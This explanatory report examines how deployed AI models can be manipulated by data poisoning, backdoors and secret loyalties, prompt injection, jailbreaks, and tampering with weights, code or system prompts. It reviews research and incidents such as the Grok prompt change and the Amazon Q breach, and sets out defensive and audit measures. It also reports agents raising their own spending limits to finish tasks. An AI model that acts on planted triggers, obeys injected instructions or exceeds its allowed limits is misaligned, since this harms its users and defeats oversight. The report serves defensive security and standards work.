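# Security standards against outside manipulation of deployed AI models, and who should set and audit them

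## What outside manipulation is and where attackers can get in

Outside manipulation of an AI model is any attempt by people other than its developer or rightful operator to change, secretly or improperly, how the model behaves in use. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text, computer code or commands by predicting them piece by piece. A handful of companies develop the most capable models and serve each one to very many customers, so one successful attack can affect many of them. An attack can also be hard to notice, because a manipulated model may answer almost every question as well as before and still write insecure code for one chosen customer, or send a user's money to a stranger after reading a malicious web page.

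Governments have come to rely on these systems too. Sixty-four percent of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, according to Ernst & Young figures cited in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### From training data to a working assistant

A language model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. In pre-training, an automatic procedure runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion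 tokens (word fragments) of training text.

The next stage is fine-tuning. People write sample answers, others say which of several answers they prefer, and further training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely, including refusals where the developer wants them. The developer then loads the weights onto servers and adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before anything a user types. Many products also include software that adds documents or web pages to the model's input and carries out commands the model writes. A model that acts and reads the results in a loop is called an agent.

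Suppose a company develops a coding assistant and sells it to a bank, whose engineers let it read and edit the bank's software. An attacker who wants to put faulty code into that software can try to get in at four places.

The earliest point of entry is the training data. The assistant learned to program partly from public code repositories, where anyone can publish. An attacker can plant material there that may end up in the next training run, which is called data poisoning. The attacker cannot be sure that the material will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray". Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes someone inside the company.

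Someone with access to the developer's systems could also replace the finished weights with a doctored set, rewrite the system prompt, or tamper with the software that trains and serves the model. Even without a break-in, an assistant built on another firm's model may contain hidden behaviour that was already in that model.

As it works, the assistant reads the bank's files, but also software manuals, bug reports and web pages that outsiders wrote. Instructions hidden in any of these can divert it, an attack called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with no separate marking to show that the engineer's request is an order and the manual is only information. They compare the weakness to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands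 into an ordinary input field.

The last way in is the user's own request. An engineer at the bank, or anyone who has got hold of a login, can word a request so that the assistant does something its safeguards should prevent. Such a request is usually called a jailbreak.

These four places match fairly well the four capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues use to classify attackers: control of training data, control of the model, control of the resources a model reads, and the ability to query it. One difference is that control of the model, in their sense, extends to ordinary customers who fine-tune a model through a public service and to anyone who downloads weights that a developer has released. They also point out that different organisations often carry out the different steps. One firm may collect the data, another train the model and a third build the product, which matters when deciding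 who is accountable for the result. A flaw in the underlying model can pass into every product built on it, but the bank is responsible for a flaw in how it connected the assistant to its email.

### Integrity, and why a learned habit is hard to inspect

Security engineers protect three properties of information. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see it. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the open-source security group OpenSSF, defines availability as "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Integrity, in the US statutory definition that NIST reproduces, means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". A thief who copies the coding assistant's weights breaches confidentiality, and an outage interrupts availability. Someone who trains the assistant to leave security holes in the bank's login page violates the assistant's integrity,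 even if nothing leaks and the service stays up.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Outages immediately cost developers revenue, so market incentives protect availability. Confidentiality at least has RAND's report on securing model weights, which sets out a scale of security levels. They found no equivalent for integrity.

Part of the reason is technical. In ordinary software, a programmer writes each instruction, and a reviewer can read the lines that changed between versions. A model has no line containing an instruction such as "write weak code for this bank". If it has learned that behavior, the behavior comes from the combined effect of a huge number of weights, all of which training was changing anyway. A developer can compute a hash of the finished weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and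 check later that the servers are running the same file. This detects a swapped file, but not poisoning that happened before the hash was computed. During training there is no settled version to compare against, because the weights change at every step.

Some tampering is easy to detect. Setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden drop in performance that is clear from a comparison with the developer's saved records. Behaviour acquired through training is harder to detect. The inspector has to test the model and hope to find the circumstances in which it misbehaves, or examine its internal workings with methods that Banerjee and Aarne consider more promising but still immature.

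Definitions of integrity differ. Banerjee and Aarne define it as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, which excludes a web page that diverts the coding assistant without changing the model. Vassilev and colleagues count prompt injection as an integrity violation because the system departs from its intended purpose and produces what the attacker wants. The difference matters because an inspector who verified only the weights would pass an assistant that was following an attacker's instructions. For the bank, the broader definition seems better, since the damage is the same either way.

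### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne separate two aims of attacks that change the model itself. Sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or wastefully slow, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. They expect performance tests to reveal sabotage fairly easily, and they doubted that anyone would invest much in it yet, because AI was not yet instrumental to weapons development. By their own reasoning, this doubt will no longer be justified once armed forces depend on these systems.

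Subversion has three grades. The mildest is systematic bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because the slant appears everywhere, an evaluator can find it by repeatedly asking politically sensitive questions. Removing it is harder, and so is agreeing on what counts as neutral.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A coding assistant with a backdoor might work faultlessly until it meets a naming convention used only by government contractors, then start introducing small vulnerabilities. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined case set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company to learn how it filters its data, then plant material in public code that will pass those filters. The resulting assistant weakens American software for nine months before anyone finds out, and by then nobody can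 tell which code is sound. A lot has to go right for the attackers in this scenario, but it shows how access to a company's systems can make poisoning its training data from outside far more reliable.

The most serious grade is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations, adapting to each without needing a trigger.

Banerjee and Aarne call backdoors "already technically feasible" and say governments should be testing for bias today. They place full secret loyalties in the near future, because they think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for anyone. But Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited form into open models of up to 32 billion weights. The models favoured one politician under narrow conditions, and tests that relied on questioning them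 mostly missed it. These models did not scheme, so the result falls short of what Banerjee and Aarne fear, but it suggests that loyalty to a particular person is not purely a future problem. Banerjee and Aarne also note that the same method of attack may produce a backdoor or a secret loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. If so, a familiar kind of poisoning could have worse effects in a stronger model.

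### Who would do it

States come first on Banerjee and Aarne's list of potential attackers. They have money, skilled staff and knowledge of software flaws that nobody has yet patched, and they can recruit employees or compromise suppliers. Their motives range from gaining military advantage to sabotaging infrastructure. The diplomatic consequences of getting caught are their main deterrent.

Insiders have less money but need less, because they already have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Some act from ideology or a personal grievance. Others work for a foreign intelligence service, so the outside attacker and the insider are part of the same operation. The two also overlap when an outsider steals an employee's credentials and poses as that employee. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to attempt an attack and somewhat deterred by the threat of prison.

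They give terrorist groups the same rating but a lower chance of success. These groups might want to spread their cause through a widely used model or disable military systems. Their small budgets and limited skills would probably restrict them to crude poisoning of public data.

These ratings are the judgement of two authors and are not based on a count of incidents. Their leading real case does not fit the list, because the attacker worked alone, with no evident state backing, and so had fewer resources than any attacker they rank. In 2025, a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" planted text in public code repositories. According to the source they cite, DeepSeek's R1 model later trained on that text, which gave users a way past its safeguards. Pliny co-wrote that source, so it calls for some caution.

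They rank criminals low as a threat because corrupting a model takes expertise and pays badly compared with ransomware or data theft. They consider a scheme to make financial models recommend certain shares, but conclude that it would be hard to time, likely to attract regulators and more trouble than simpler fraud. This reasoning is persuasive for attacks on training data or weights.

It does not carry over to prompt injection, where the attacker needs only a web page or an email and the model may have access to a wallet. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for this purpose. Neither report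 establishes how much money anyone has lost. There is some second-hand evidence that such attacks can work. According to *วิจัย AI Agent ขยายวงเงินคริปโตเอง 9 ใน 10 รุ่นไม่ปลอดภัย*, a Thai news item from HeadTopics, researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale sent deceptive emails to agents built on ten models, and five raised a spending limit and paid the attacker, although the user had asked only for a summary of the email. A security plan that considered only the attackers listed by Banerjee and Aarne would leave out people with an obvious financial motive.

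### Neighbouring problems

Stealing a model's weights is different from manipulating the model, because the deployed model still behaves as its developer intended. But the two risks are linked, since an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to replace them, and a thief can study the copy at leisure for weaknesses to use against the original.

Misuse becomes manipulation when someone defeats a restriction that the developer imposed, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as its own class of attack. Jailbreaks therefore count as manipulation, even when the user is a paying customer. A fraudster who asks a model for a polite business letter and uses it in a scam has misused the model but not manipulated it.

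Models also misbehave with no outsider involved. According to HeadTopics, before any attacker was involved in the same Cornell Tech and Yale tests, nine of the ten models raised their own spending limit to finish a task. The two kinds of failure can look alike, so a bank that finds holes in its assistant's code may not know at first whether the cause is an attacker, a badly trained model or a mistake.

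### The vocabulary of checking

A standard is a published set of requirements that someone can check a developer's practice against. It might require two people to approve any change to the coding assistant's weights. Requirements can also come from regulations or contracts, according to *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

An evaluation tests what a model or safeguard does under stated conditions. For example, it might measure how often the coding assistant obeys instructions hidden in a manual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified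 party, and it draws on both evaluation and verification. In the independent audits that the paper proposes for leading AI developers, the auditor comes from outside the organisation and sees non-public evidence. An auditor of the coding assistant could read the approval logs and interview the engineers as well as question the model.

Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. *What is certification?* (2021), from the IAF, the former international forum of accreditation bodies, gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how an organisation manages information security. Because the certificate covers the organisation's security management rather than its models, a developer could hold it and still serve a model with a backdoor.

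In accreditation, an accreditation body formally recognises that a certification body is fit to do its work. DNV, a company that sells certification, says in *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* that checks, typically annual, assess whether auditors are competent and follow the rules, and that a certifier that keeps falling short can lose its accreditation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that the field establish an accreditation programme for auditors of the most advanced AI developers.

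## Poisoned training data and how to keep it out

Poisoned data can reach a model at any stage of training, but the access an attacker needs varies by stage. Pre-training is the most exposed because developers take much of the text from the public web. Their software copies web pages and code repositories in bulk, filters remove spam and offensive material, and what remains may be used in training months later. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used public collection of training text.

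Developers also buy data, especially the sample answers they use in fine-tuning. An attacker could join the contractor that writes those answers, though Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied this route much less than poisoning through the public web.

Users can also poison training data. If a developer trains a model on thumbs-up ratings, a group of attackers could coax bad answers out of it and reward them, which Banerjee and Aarne think could gradually shift its behaviour. Attackers can also target the classifier, a separate model that screens requests for jailbreaks. Some developers retrain their classifiers automatically on examples generated from new attacks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that instructions hidden in those attacks can get poisoned examples into the classifier's training set, making it block harmless requests. They say that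 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses this retraining method in its live safeguards.

To poison the rest of the fine-tuning data, which is private, an attacker usually needs an insider, who can also read the filters and write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet private data less strictly because they expect more trouble from the internet than from colleagues. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. Guo, Shi and Zhu (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, studied a late stage of training in which a model practises on tasks and software rewards correct results. They installed a backdoor by poisoning less than 2% of the training set. When the trigger was present, the models' scores on safety tests fell by 73% on average.

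### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data. If an attacker had to control 0.1% of a training set, the attack would gradually become impractical as training sets grew. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the percentage was the right measure.

The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set that were designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. They measured success by comparing the perplexity of the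 output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the phrase. An increase of 50 was enough to indicate visibly damaged text.

Poisoning the training data with 100 documents did not work. With 250, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

The largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so they came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training set. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training set. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

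The pattern held in some smaller experiments. Souly and colleagues taught an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, and fine-tuned two other models to answer harmful requests that were followed by a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This result does not show that an attacker could compromise the bank's coding assistant in the same way. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach and easy to notice. In its account of the study, Anthropic says earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that weaken code or bypass safeguards, and that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in larger models. The study also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. When the researchers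 kept training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main problem is getting chosen material through collection and filtering, not the number of documents needed. Someone who could guarantee that one page would enter the training set could make that page longer. The study bypassed collection and filtering by putting the documents directly into the training set.

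*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested how model size affects vulnerability to poisoned fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, on 5,000 examples each. In the poisoned runs, between 25 and 100 of those examples were harmful. Larger models generally learned to answer dangerous questions, or to repeat a political slant, faster than smaller ones. They also tended to learn faster a backdoor that weakened their code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but this trend was not statistically significant. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the larger versions were less affected, and excluding the Gemma 2 family makes the code result significant in most of the analyses.

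The lowest poisoning rate in these tests was 0.5%, and Bowen and colleagues concede that an attacker relying on the public web might manage only a tiny fraction of that. Their results and those of Souly and colleagues make it unwise to count on a model's size for protection. Neither study shows that an outsider could plant a working code backdoor in a leading commercial model.

### A filter that knows the attack

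Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned material first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) gives reason to doubt that examining the data helps the defender.

Researchers had one model write short answers to everyday prompts while secretly favouring a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that seemed to hint at the target. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as a temperature conversion or a one-line definition, but other models fine-tuned on them still picked up the preference. When asked in 50 different ways to name a favourite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "Catholicism" 64% of the time, even with a random tenth of the poisoned data removed. Models trained on clean answers almost never gave that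 answer.

The researchers next gave a filtering model a full description of the attack, including its target. The filter caught 1.4% of the samples in the Catholicism set. GPT-4.1, trained on the remaining samples, named Catholicism 66% of the time. When another model reworded every answer, the figure fell only to 44%. The filter did work against several older kinds of attack, where it caught every poisoned sample.

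This attack needs much more material than the gibberish backdoor. The main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. In a separate test, the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 working as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A person posting on the web could hardly reach such shares, but an employee could, as could a company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset. The experiments planted preferences, not faulty code, and did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything odd.

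### The DeepSeek R1 claim

The case most often cited as real-world poisoning rests on thin evidence. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a short request mentioning Pliny's earlier jailbreaks made DeepSeek's R1 model drop its safeguards while the model had no live internet connection.

R1 may well have trained on Pliny's repository, as they conclude, but they don't report examining DeepSeek's training data or getting confirmation from the company. They also report no control, such as trying the same request with an invented name or on a model that predates the repository. Without one, they can't rule out that R1 had learned about Pliny from other text and complied, or that the wording would have worked on an unpoisoned model.

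Prompt injection is easily mistaken for poisoning. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes Pliny getting Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, which some observers attributed to poisoning. By Pliny's description, the model's search tool had fetched text that Pliny had planted online months before, so the attack was prompt injection. The R1 case is better described as a plausible sign that jailbreak text from the public web got into a training set than as an established attack, which is how Banerjee and Aarne treat it.

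### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

If poisoned data gets past the filters, the developer can still look for its effects in the model. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models that were helpful under evaluation but turned harmful when the context changed, for example when the system prompt gave a different year. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and the study made many people pessimistic about catching such models at all.

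Later results are more encouraging, at least in the laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several. Simple detectors that read a model's internal activity could predict when a sleeper agent would misbehave, ranking a harmful case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. A specialised form of training also made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. In these experiments, though, the researchers already knew the models were compromised.

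A scanner has the harder job of deciding whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. In February 2026 Microsoft announced research towards one for models with downloadable weights in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner tries to make a model repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings and checks how each one affects the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it identified 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass such a test about once in 18 tries. The 88% figure is for backdoors that always produce the same output. For backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The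 largest model tested had 14 billion weights, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more.

False-alarm rates can also depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Its original method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. After a correction, it flagged no clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run. The models were small, and for one family the threshold depended on a single clean example.

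Triggers also take many forms. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists attacks in which the trigger is a set of fragments scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model again. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent sends out secret login details only when the system date falls in 2026. A scanner that searches for one fixed phrase could miss all of these. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for phrases close to the trigger rather than an exact match. On a copy of the sleeper-agent experiment with a deployment tag as its trigger, the method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so the result would give an investigator a useful lead rather than proof.

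Another option is to monitor the model while it runs. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a large model's output with the predictions of a small "draft" model, which some services already use to speed up their answers. When a backdoor is triggered, the two suddenly stop matching. In the main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered requests passed as normal, and most false alarms came from very short answers. The method can fail if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, which could happen if both models were trained on the same poisoned data.

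### What a developer can do and an outsider can check

The most basic measure is to keep source records. The developer records the address and collection time of each web document, the model that produced any machine-written text, and every later change to the dataset. An outside auditor could trace randomly chosen documents back to their origin, or check that a supplier's delivery matches what went into training. After an incident, the records help identify other material from the same source. They cannot show that the material was harmless when it arrived, because a poisoned Wikipedia article could still have a complete and accurate record.

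Filtering is meant to catch such an article, and an auditor can test a filter by planting known bad samples and counting how many get through. But a filter has to be extremely accurate to matter. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion weights that trains on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents. If the attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker must plant 250,000. At the 1,680 tokens per document that Souly and colleagues measured, that makes 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the collection. This assumes that the number 250 holds for a model nearly 400 times larger than any they tested. It also assumes that the filter misses documents at random, which favors the defender, because an attacker who finds one version that passes can make many more like it. The developer can't simply make the filter stricter, because wrongly discarding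 even 1% of the clean text would lose a trillion tokens.

The test with planted samples is also limited, because it measures only how well the filter catches the kinds of poison the auditor thought of. A developer could score perfectly and still let through the answers that Draganov and colleagues produced.

Restricted write access deals mainly with insiders and intruders. The developer can keep datasets on storage that nobody can overwrite, require two people to approve any change, and regularly recompute the hashes. The filters need the same protection, because someone who weakens them can let poisoned data through without altering the dataset. An outside auditor can check all of this fairly easily by reading approval logs, recomputing a sample of hashes or asking to see an unauthorised change fail. These controls don't help if the data was already poisoned when the company collected or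 bought it, or if the people with approval rights collude. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many such controls slow down work, which is one reason companies resist them.

Tests on held-out data, meaning questions the model did not see in training, are cheap to run, and an outsider can repeat them. They can reveal crude sabotage or a general slant, but they are close to useless on their own for finding backdoors. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoored agents lost less than 1% on a standard conversation benchmark, although their triggers worked more than 94% of the time. Direct questions work somewhat better. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, a judging model flagged a problem every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. The judging model did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

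Draganov and colleagues recommend inspecting the trained model's internals, along with keeping records of the data's sources and checking the data as a whole. An auditor can scan a model for backdoors without relying on the developer's account of its data, but needs access to the weights. Some methods also require the version from before fine-tuning or a comparable clean model. A clean result covers only the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find. It also applies only to the copy the auditor scanned, so the developer still has to show, for example with signed checkpoints, that customers are using the same one.

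## Tampering with weights, code and system prompts

An intruder in the developer's systems, or an employee working for an outsider, can corrupt a model by changing its weights, the code around them or the instructions it receives, even without poisoning its data.

The most thorough method is a model swap, in which the attacker trains a doctored version of the model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. An attacker targeting the bank's coding assistant could steal a copy of the weights, fine-tune it on examples of weak login code and load the result onto the developer's servers. Banerjee and Aarne think most direct changes to weights are easy to spot, except for swaps. A carefully trained substitute could do as well as the original on every routine test.

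Changes to the training code, such as a weakened data filter, have no effect until a training run finishes. An attacker can get results sooner by changing the serving code, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers. A few added lines could insert an extra instruction into every request from one customer, or send that customer's requests to a different model, without changing the official weights. Both kinds of code also rely on software packages that other people write, so an attacker can tamper with a package and wait for the developer to install it.

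The system prompt takes the least skill to change, because it is ordinary text. Anyone who can edit it can almost immediately alter how the assistant treats all its users. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the model.

### From the training run to the server

A developer can detect a swapped model by comparing the deployed file's hash with the original's. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

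But an intruder who can replace the weights may be able to replace the recorded hash as well. A digital signature deals with this problem. The signer signs the hash with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the hash. An intruder without the private key can replace both the file and the hash but can't produce a valid signature for the new hash.

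Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and verifying them at each stage, though they don't set out a full procedure. For the coding assistant, the training system might save a checkpoint when training finishes, compute its hash, and sign a record of the hash, training settings and dataset version. The private key would be stored in a hardware device that signs on request but never releases the key, so an engineer with access to the training system could not copy it.

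The evaluation team checks that signature before testing, then signs its own results, which include the same hash so that they refer to one exact file. Developers often compress a model afterwards to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash. Someone then has to sign a new record linking the compressed version to the original, and the evaluation team should repeat at least some of its tests.

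Next, two people outside the training team approve the release. Banerjee and Aarne want the log to show who approved it, what testing took place and how the developer intends the model to behave. Before loading the weights, each server recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and confirms that this version is the one currently approved. The last check is needed because old versions also have valid signatures, so an attacker who could not forge a signature might still restore an old version with a weakness that the developer has since fixed.

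Banerjee and Aarne also recommend checking the model periodically while it is in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Otherwise, a compromised server could report the right hash while running the wrong weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, calls for processors that can prove their identity and show which firmware they started with. The proof relies on keys inside the chip, so the person checking it does not have to trust the server.

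### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that someone with the private key, or with access to the device that holds it, signed a particular file. Like a hash, it can't show whether the file was tampered with before it was signed. If an insider altered the code partway through training to add a backdoor, the system will sign the backdoored model, and all the later checks will succeed.

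To rule this out, an auditor would have to check the training run itself, for example by repeating it and seeing whether it produces the same weights. Two runs with the same data and settings can currently end with slightly different weights, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on training runs that anyone can reproduce exactly. Even if runs were exactly reproducible, repeating a whole run would cost about as much as the original.

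The other approach is to record everything at each step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random numbers used. Banerjee and Aarne expect this to overwhelm storage systems, and a rough calculation supports them. A model with 520 billion weights takes up about one terabyte at two bytes per weight. Saving the weights alone at every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 100 petabytes. A developer could save fewer snapshots, but an auditor would then know less about what happened between them.

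### Limiting who can make a change

Signatures can't catch tampering that happens before signing, so developers also need to control who can alter the model, the code and the prompt. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends giving each person and piece of software only the access their work requires. It also recommends splitting sensitive tasks between teams so that nobody can make a far-reaching change alone.

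In July 2025, an outsider added malicious code to a version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, that runs as an extension for a popular code editor. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the system that built the extension had a token with inappropriately broad permissions for its public code repository. The outsider used the token to add the code, and the release process automatically included it in the next version.

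INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that the code ran when a user opened the extension and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. The attacker had made a syntax error that caused the call to fail, which limited the damage. The attack changed the software around the model, not its weights, so checking the weights' hash would not have detected it. Signing the finished extension would not have helped either, because Amazon would have signed the malicious code along with everything else.

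An isolated build system offers some protection against this kind of attack. It assembles each release on a clean machine from a recorded version of the source code and keeps the signing key where the build steps can't reach it, so an intruder can't insert code during assembly. In Amazon's case, the malicious code was already in the official repository, so catching it would also have required someone to review the changes before release.

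Two-person approval is meant to provide that review. The strongest versions don't depend on people following the rules. For example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can authorise an operation alone. The NIST security catalogue on which they base their standard advises rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. Approval can still fail if the second person signs requests without checking them, or if an attacker steals two logins and uses them to give both approvals.

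xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a review process for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, but it failed in May 2025. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how Grok began raising claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the review. xAI promised further checks on its employees and began publishing Grok's prompts.

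xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025). Two such incidents in three months suggest that the company had an approval rule but no reliable way to enforce it. If Grok's servers had accepted only prompts with two valid signatures, the May change would have failed unless the person making it could also alter the servers.

xAI's own statement is the main evidence for what happened. The company did not name the person or explain the motive, and there is no public evidence that an outsider was involved, so this looks like an insider case. But an employee working for a foreign government could have exploited the same weakness. People noticed the change quickly because the replies were so strange. They might have taken much longer to notice a prompt that made Grok slightly more likely to recommend one company's products. Publishing the prompts helps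 outsiders see what xAI says it is using, though they cannot confirm that the live system uses the same text.

### Logs and rollback

A log is not much use against a rogue administrator who can edit it. The developer can send entries to write-once storage or to a separate system that the administrator does not control. The developer can also include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that the hashes no longer match if someone deletes or rewrites an old entry. An auditor can later sample the entries and ask to see the approval for each change.

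A change that bypasses the logging system leaves no entry, so it helps to compare the log with what is running. If the hash of the live system prompt differs from the hash in the latest approved entry, someone has changed the prompt without permission, and an automatic check could detect this within minutes.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping backups so that developers can recover from tampering by rolling back to an earlier version. How well this works depends on what the attacker changed. xAI could undo the change to Grok by restoring some text. Amazon revoked the credentials, removed the malicious code and released a new version, but the old one was already on customers' computers, and INCIBE told users to remove it. If an attacker planted a backdoor early in training, every later checkpoint might contain it, and the developer could lose months of work. Restoring a clean coding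 assistant would also not fix the faulty code it had already written for the bank.

### Employees and contractors

Access limits are less effective against people who need wide access to do their jobs, so developers also vet and monitor their staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers. People in the lowest tier get basic checks, while those in the top two tiers and their referees are interviewed. Monitoring becomes stricter with each tier, and former employees may face restrictions after they leave. Only people in the top tier may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

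Thiergart and colleagues are not sure this is enough. Private companies cannot match a government security clearance, and the draft leaves open whether governments would have to help. Criminal law may also be a weaker deterrent than it seems. Banerjee and Aarne say the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. But to their knowledge, no court has decided whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

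Senior executives are a particular problem because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review that follows. If the chief executive can suspend a two-person rule, it offers little protection against the chief executive or someone who has stolen their credentials.

Contractors with access to a model pose a risk, as do the company's own staff. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group of users reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, on the day its limited release began. The group got in through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The essay is a second-hand account, and it does not suggest that the group changed the model. Checking hashes or signatures would not have stopped the group,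 because the model was genuine.

The control on contractor access failed. A developer can give each contractor a separate login that expires, accept it only from approved devices and watch for unusual use. These measures would also help against tampering if a contractor's account allowed changes to the model or its prompt.

### RAND's five security levels

How much of this protection a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack. The best-known scale of security levels is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024). The report sets out measures for five levels, and each level includes the measures from those below it. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimates which attackers could use each one.

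RAND's report covers only theft and other ways of copying a model. RAND acknowledges that integrity matters but leaves it out, along with data poisoning and most prompt injection. Many of the report's measures would still make tampering harder. RAND doesn't sort them into these columns, and some belong partly in both of the last two.

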